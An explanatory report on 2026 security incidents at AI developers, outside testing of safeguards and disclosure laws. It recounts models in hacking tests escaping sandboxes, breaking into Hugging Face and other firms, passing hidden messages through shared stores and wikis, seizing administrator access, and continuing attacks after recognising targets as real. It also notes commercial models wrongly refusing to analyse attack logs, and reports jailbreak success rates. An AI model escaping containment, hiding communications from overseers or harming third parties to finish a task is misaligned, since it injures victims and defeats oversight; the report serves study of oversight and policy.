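In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed unpublished documents and then the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code is a separate program that uses the model, so its source code doesn't contain Claude's weights, but it can show competitors and attackers how the product works. Protecting weights strictly does little to prevent such mistakes, because companies usually handle documents and product code on other systems.

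Outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model from the time it was announced in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites this as one sign that developers control their least restricted models less tightly than people had assumed. Such access is less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic can close an account.

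On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Officials say the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, 2026, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November.

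OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But the device could have recorded discussions of unpublished research and product plans, which the US Justice Department says executives regularly hold in the meeting room. The recorder's contents were encrypted, so it is hard to tell what it captured.

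Later in October, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

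Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral says it followed research standards. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also says its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic closed the access the same day. The agents still reached pay details and job offers.

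*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral has ties to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort associated with Musk. Musk's AI company competes with Anthropic, so there is some reason to check Cathedral's claims carefully, but Anthropic has confirmed the main one.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

To find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, developers test how well it can hack. They switch off the classifiers that would normally block such work so that they can measure what the model itself can do. The main safeguard left is the sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

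In July, OpenAI ran one of these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The models escaped the sandbox through a software flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

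Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and announced on 16 July that it had been attacked by an AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was, and said it had told the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

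OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only in a narrow sense. According to the technical report, the decisive alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

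OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same hacking test but decided to let the test continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

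Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these signs. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The people in charge of incidents didn't know about the agents' messages or why they mattered, so each alert probably looked like a local problem with one piece of software.

The full extent of the activity is less certain. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe, although its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident and a few more during other tests. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May and had used public wikis to pass messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then looked for similar activity and found it. OpenAI's July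 statement may have been honest, but the company evidently hadn't yet found everything. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such accidents, links to these reports.

Other companies' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried wrongly refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

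### One supplier, four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents.

In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Opus wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

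Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The program stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

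Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular, the security company that built the tests, had left them connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the open connection. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything. It was still trying to reach the third.

The same supplier's mistakes affected other developers. OpenAI said that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test from Irregular because the fictional target again had a real company's web address. Mann first reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

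Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini didn't retrieve any information. According to Google, Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

Google learned of these cases in July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises the delay in its headline. Google said it waited because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. That is a fair point about how serious the cases were, but other developers using the same supplier would have benefited from knowing about them sooner.

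The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a related accident in late July. AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation. It knows of no resulting harm.

### Were the models or the tests at fault?

In July, Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic revised this view after a longer investigation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

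In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames its models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing and their willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

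The Next Web attributes the incidents more to the supplier, because one company built all the tests that led to Anthropic's incidents. Both explanations can be right. A properly sealed test would have prevented those incidents, as Anthropic says, and a more careful model would have stopped sooner. But OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox that had not been left open, so better configuration alone is not enough.

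### Why these count as security failures

These tests belong beside leaks and break-ins, even though no outsider attacked OpenAI or Anthropic, because the controls that failed are the ones a developer needs to protect its weights. A sandbox that a model can escape could also leak data, and a supplier that mistakenly leaves a test connected to the internet could do the same with something more valuable.

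The OpenAI incident also put the company itself at risk. Its agents gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A thief trying to steal model weights would want much the same access. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems, which shows how one precaution can limit the damage when another fails.

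Log review also failed. Anthropic had the records of its tests all along, but generally checked only a sample of them afterwards. Its July search missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude read those and found no further cases as serious.

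### Sorting the incidents

The incidents had different causes and exposed different things, so no single measure would have prevented them all.

| Incident | Main cause | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Own error | Unpublished documents, then source code |
| Anthropic, from April | Supplier's access | Use of a restricted model |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Test isolation | Hugging Face's credentials, code and internal data, and part of OpenAI's research systems |
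| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google tests | Test isolation and supplier error | Other organisations' systems and data |
| OpenAI, September | Insider (alleged) | Possibly executives' conversations |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, October | Outside attack through a supplier's software | Staff, sales and some customer data |

Suppliers or contractors played a part in three of the six incidents in the table. This may be because developers guard their own systems better than suppliers guard theirs, or because every large company depends on many suppliers, any of which can make a mistake.

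The table is also a poor guide to which company was the most careless. Anthropic appears in four of the rows, but it found its test incidents by going back through its own records and then published them. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Google's cases became public only because a newspaper asked. Willison's list has entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK institute, but none for xAI or a Chinese developer. They may have had no such accidents, or they may not have looked for them or told anyone.

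### How much does the absence of stolen weights prove?

The absence of public reports is good evidence that nobody stole a leading closed model and published it, because thousands of people would have downloaded the file and noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a secret theft. A foreign intelligence service would have every reason to hide what it had taken, and the developer might never find out, or might prefer to tell only the authorities if it did.

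If each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public within a year, and two took place in 2026, there would still be a 49% chance that neither became public in that time (0.7² = 0.49). The 30% is a guess, and the true figure could be lower for thefts by a skilled state, since most of the best-resourced attacks known to RAND's experts stayed secret.

The test incidents are another reason for caution about the companies' statements that nobody reached their weights. The intruders in those cases weren't trying to stay hidden from their victims for months, and some used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, yet at least two organisations failed to notice them. Anthropic took seven months to find one case in its own records. The companies' statements are still some evidence, particularly where an incident involved systems with no connection to the weights, but they depend on the same kind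 of monitoring.

### What the companies have changed

OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and locked away its weights. It removed the shared software store from the test environment and required stronger sandboxes for all work there. It also promised closer monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents, which addresses teams' failure to pass on what they knew. After its agents breached an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI added monitoring that lets staff intervene at once and stop a training run if a model improperly accesses the internet.

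Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that monitors them as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists rules that Anthropic has asked outside testers to accept. Testers should work without internet access by default, check the isolation before every test, and make sure each exercise is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the exercise for a solution.

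Testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second statement can be false, and if it is, the model has a reason to treat everything it finds online as part of the exercise.

Real-time blocking looks more promising than reading the logs later. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents, but its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim to be in a simulation. Newer models also behave better, though not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

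Anthropic had already begun a large security effort in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by suppliers.

The intruders had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Meta attributed the incident to Irregular's misconfiguration, in a public explanation much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

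OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what happened, and asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents. METR gets an initial eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

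## How do outsiders test whether safeguards work?

METR investigated Anthropic after something had gone wrong, but other outsiders attack safeguards in advance, and they often get through. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute reported finding a way past the safeguards of every system it had attacked, although one took a specialist more than seven hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four leading models in July 2026 and found cheap ways past the safeguards of two, but no cheap way past those of the other two. Outsiders know less about how well companies guard their own computers, because the public usually sees only a certificate.

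### What a safeguard test measures

A test of a model's abilities measures what the model can do, such as write working malware, and testers often switch off the safeguards to run it. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the malware with the safeguards on. One result is a poor predictor of the other. In a public competition run by the UK AI Security Institute, people attacked many models, and differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted the attacks. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into safeguards.

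Testers measure the attacker's effort in hours, attempts or dollars. They also need to measure how much help the attacker gets, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A model that complies may also give an answer that is wrong or too technical for a beginner to use.

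The remaining measure is how many harmless requests the safeguards block, since a chatbot that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for both harmful and harmless requests from tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran for the company. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that the answers that got through varied widely in risk.

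Safeguards can hinder honest users much more in cybersecurity. Defenders sometimes write a small attack to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. In OpenAI's own test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks for ordinary users and 92% for verified users of Daybreak Blue.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each one. Suppose a weapons project requires answers to 50 forbidden questions, and each takes two hours of trial and error. Getting all the answers would take 100 hours. If the attacker instead spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, the answers then take almost no extra effort, and anyone the attacker shares the jailbreak with can skip the seven hours.

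OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer for a similar reason. It expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated help with their particular problems, which would give the company several chances to block them.

Testers count universal jailbreaks differently. Timm and colleagues required an attack to succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields. The main result of Cunningham and colleagues concerns attacks that got full answers to all eight of their test questions. An attack that got full answers to seven of the eight would meet a 75% rule but would not count toward that result.

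### What government testers found

The UK institute's staff pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation. In one comparison, they tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

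The institute presents this as progress, and it probably is, but it didn't name the systems, so some of the difference could be between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. He called time a "pretty rough metric". It also measures how long the first person needs to find an attack, and others may then only need to copy it.

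Results depend heavily on the subject too. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break them on other harmful requests. A company can therefore truthfully report that a model's biology safeguards resisted expert attacks, even while users easily get other forbidden material out of it. In some cases, the system answered the UK AI Security Institute's harmful requests without a jailbreak.

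Government testers can get much more access than the public. OpenAI says it gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It says it also let testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some protections to let them attack the others separately. This access makes weaknesses easier for testers to find than for criminals, though criminals can search for as long as they like. The institute says its 2025 biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

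The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published less about misuse safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about CAISI's work. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they could have let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI and the UK institute also attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic changed the design as a result.

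### What bounty hunters found

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, as a baseline for the newer ones.

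Participants found 13 serious failures of the old design in 695,000 queries. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The first redesign had two serious failures in 226,000 queries. Only one of those attacks worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. The redesign's failure rate was less than half the old design's, but both designs had few failures. If they had been equally weak, the redesign would still have done this well by luck about one time in four.

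The next, cheaper version had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, and no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty shows only what its participants could do, and the most capable attackers may not have taken part.

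In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished system, no one got full answers to all eight questions. The system also flagged far less ordinary traffic than the 2025 system had refused, so Anthropic didn't achieve this simply by blocking more. But 1,700 hours is only about one person's working year, and a criminal group or a state could easily put in that much work. Outsiders supplied the attacks, but Anthropic chose the questions and had language models grade the answers.

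### How the developers compare

Few tests use the same attacks on several companies' models. Timm and colleagues ran one for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

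| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok. This reflects very badly on xAI, and poorly on Google, because the attacks required few resources and other companies had already shown how to stop them. Grok's weakness also limits what better safeguards can achieve, since someone Claude turns away can try Grok.

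The zeros are less conclusive, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, though these are often more powerful. Timm and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their test as a minimum standard. They didn't test election misuse, but they suspect that models that fail on weapons and hacking, where companies have worked hardest, are weak elsewhere too.

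OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that surround it in public use, and the model refused only 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology attacks. Those attacks were harder than most because OpenAI had built them to beat its earlier models. Given that low refusal rate, FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak suggests that the filters provided much of the protection.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares how safely each system responds to ordinary harmful requests and to the same kinds of request under known attacks. It calls the drop in safety the "Resilience Gap". Attacks often weakened safeguards substantially, including on very sensitive subjects. Safeguards on smaller models seemed to weaken more, though MLCommons tested too few systems to be sure.

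A small gap doesn't always mean a system is safe. A system that falls from 70% safe answers to 60% under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 75%, but it is less safe both before and after. A few systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been reacting to the jailbreak's familiar wording or format and not to the harmful request inside it, in which case an unfamiliar attack might work better.

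### What security certificates cover

Companies hire specialists to check whether a thief could reach a model's weights, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure. The specialists carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into agreed systems within an agreed time. This can find weaknesses, but only in the systems the testers are allowed to examine. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, which a test of Anthropic's own machines might not have covered.

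Certificates cover more of a company's security, but in less depth. For ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, an outside body checks that a company has a working process for identifying risks, choosing protections and reviewing them. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. A "Type 1" report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. In both cases the company chooses which systems the auditors examine, which may be the ones customers use and may not include the research machines that hold unreleased models.

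Anthropic has a certificate for a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for assessing its risks. The certificate doesn't measure how well Claude resists jailbreaks or how hard its weights are to steal. Independent assessors also evaluate Anthropic's cybersecurity, and the company provides documents from such reviews through its Trust Center.

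None of these certificates shows that a company could withstand an attack by a state. Auditors mostly compare records and samples with a list of requirements, but a state would look for weaknesses the list doesn't cover. A realistic test would have to imitate the attacker in the draft SL5 standard, who can spend up to $1 billion. No auditor has that budget, or permission to blackmail engineers or tamper with chips on their way to the data centre. Intelligence services also keep their best methods secret, so a private auditor couldn't know whether the imitation was accurate.

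Certificates are still worth having, because many break-ins start with a basic failure such as an old password or a missed update. A company can also commission a private audit that goes further, for example by checking how it stores its model weights, but outsiders usually see only the company's summary.

### What makes a test credible

Outside testers need enough access to find weaknesses, and the developer needs to know that the testers won't create new ones. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to meet both needs in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in the findings, supported the project.

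Companies can give outside testers three levels of access. With "black-box" access, testers send prompts and see the replies. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to different words, or more detail about its safeguards. "White-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the design documents. Each level allows more thorough testing than the last but also increases the amount of sensitive material that could be stolen.

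The middle level is especially useful for testing safeguards, because a black-box tester who gets a refusal may not know which layer caused it. OpenAI told four private red-teaming organisations which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which could also use the model's private reasoning, found new ways to get help with cyberattacks, which it then tried to block. Those may not have met the same criteria, but they are a reason not to treat the four organisations' results as proof that the safeguards had no weaknesses.

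Testers also need time and computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. Few outsiders could match that, so they have to rely more on skill or better access.

Outside testers are rarely fully independent, because the company usually decides who gets access. Anthropic says it may fund outside evaluations. Payment doesn't make a result false, but even an unpaid tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Testers are more independent when they choose the questions, grade the answers and can publish without the company's approval.

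The case of Astra shows why publication matters, although it concerns the model's own conduct rather than misuse by users. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both findings can be true because the tests were different, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's account would have missed an important exception.

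### Are companies right to limit access?

Companies have good reasons to be careful with their weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues also worry that criminals could steal a tester's password, and that accounts could stay open after a test ends. Even the lowest level of access carries some risk, because a rival could use the model's answers for distillation.

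Testers have accidents too, as Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute did. In October the institute described changes it had made to secure its evaluations and said some work remained.

These arguments mostly support matching the protection to the access each tester gets. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only what a test requires, for a limited time. The LLaMA leak is a strong reason not to send copies of a model to dozens of laboratories, but it gives little reason to hide from a tester which filter blocked a prompt. Anthropic lets outside evaluators work through its API, so they never hold a copy of the model. Where possible, it doesn't store their prompts or the replies, which also helps keep the test questions secret.

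Publishing test results can also help attackers, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. Timm and colleagues therefore published how many jailbreaks they had found and what they cost, but sent the full transcripts only to the companies affected. Without company names, customers and governments can't tell which company has fallen behind. Naming the weakest model could send criminals to it, but at $58 per jailbreak they could find it themselves. A short delay while the company fixes the problem is reasonable. Leaving out the companies' names permanently, as the UK institute did in its trends report, seems to me to protect their reputations more than it protects the public.

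### How long a result lasts

A new version of a model can have stronger safeguards in one field and weaker ones in another. When xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's experts found for biology fell from ten to none. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose.

The company can also change the filter without changing the model. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and in August Anthropic updated its biology classifier, which was then triggered far less often. The update may have removed only false alarms, but the July result can't show whether it did, because it applies to the earlier, stricter version. Findings that a safeguard failed also go out of date, sometimes within a day, as CAISI's did.

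GPT-5.6 Sol refused OpenAI's set of high-risk biology attacks 5.8% of the time, while the same set failed against Astra 97.3% of the time. Astra is probably much more robust, but the comparison overstates the difference because the attacks came from programs that had targeted older models. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer by taking half of the attacks from a program it hadn't used in Astra's training. Attackers targeting Astra itself would still be a harder test, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

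Repeating old attacks shows only whether previously fixed weaknesses have returned, so testers have to keep looking for new ones. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood its attacks in July, but both companies have since released new flagship models, to which the July scores don't apply.

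## What must developers disclose to regulators and the public?

The biggest developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither California's nor New York's AI safety law requires them to disclose how many users they ban or how often their chatbots misinform voters. The EU and Brazil impose the strongest election-related duties. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, apparently no rule required OpenAI to tell the government, which found out in September.

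A company may disclose something because a law requires it, because it promised a government that it would, or because it chose to. Regulators can fine a company for breaking a law. A company that breaks a promise mostly faces embarrassment, and companies can stop making voluntary disclosures at any time.

The main laws requiring disclosure are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Brazil's election rules, and the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA). Promises to disclose include the Seoul commitments, the G7 code and an accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Companies also publish their own documents, such as system cards, which describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards.

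| Instrument | Elections | Abuse | Security | Whom it covers | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Catastrophic misuse only | Unreleased weights, a few kinds of incident | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only as large-scale manipulation | Severe misuse | Weights and serious incidents | Developers of the largest models on the EU market | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
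| DSA | Yes | Illegal content, removals and bans | No | ChatGPT's search, with lighter duties for others | From January 2027 for ChatGPT's new duties |
| Brazil's election rules | Yes | Deceptive campaign material | No | Campaigns and online services | 2024 |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Six companies, voluntarily | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
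| Seoul commitments | No | Severe misuse | Yes | 20 companies, voluntarily | May 2024 |
| G7 code | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Any developer that volunteers | October 2023 |
| System cards and transparency pages | If the company wishes | If the company wishes | If the company wishes | The company itself | Varies |

### California makes companies keep their own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

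These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, and how they protect unreleased model weights. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They can do this in a system card, which companies used to publish voluntarily and now often use to meet this legal requirement.

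SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to follow. It also helps explain why Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law, so breaking the voluntary policy is not in itself a violation. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have a protection in its voluntary policy could still violate the law.

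SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing. Brookings, an American think tank, overstates this when it says in its explanation of the law that the frameworks must include independent assessments.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave a million voters the wrong election date.

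California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Few events are likely to meet the definition. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy the world's strongest model, and if nobody got hurt, the law would not require a report. This is a serious gap, because the harm from a stolen model may come years later, and the authorities would have a better chance of limiting it if they knew about the theft.

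The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers thefts that cause damage to or loss of property. This definition doesn't apply to the reports companies must file.

The state keeps incident reports out of public records. From January 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without names, so the public may learn how many incidents happened but not which companies were involved. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Internal use matters because the models that caused several of the 2026 break-ins were not on sale.

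Employees may reveal more than any of these documents. The law protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53's disclosure rules, for at most $1 million per violation. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every 12 minutes, on average. The fine alone is unlikely to change a large company's behaviour, although an official finding that it misled the public might.

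### New York will require faster reports

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but had already agreed to change it. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says the act's heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish a framework and follow it.

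Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and reduced the fines.

A shorter reporting deadline achieves little if very few events count as incidents. New York may be better able to fix this than California, because its Department of Financial Services can both enforce the law and write detailed rules under it.

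### The EU's AI Act tells the regulator more than the public

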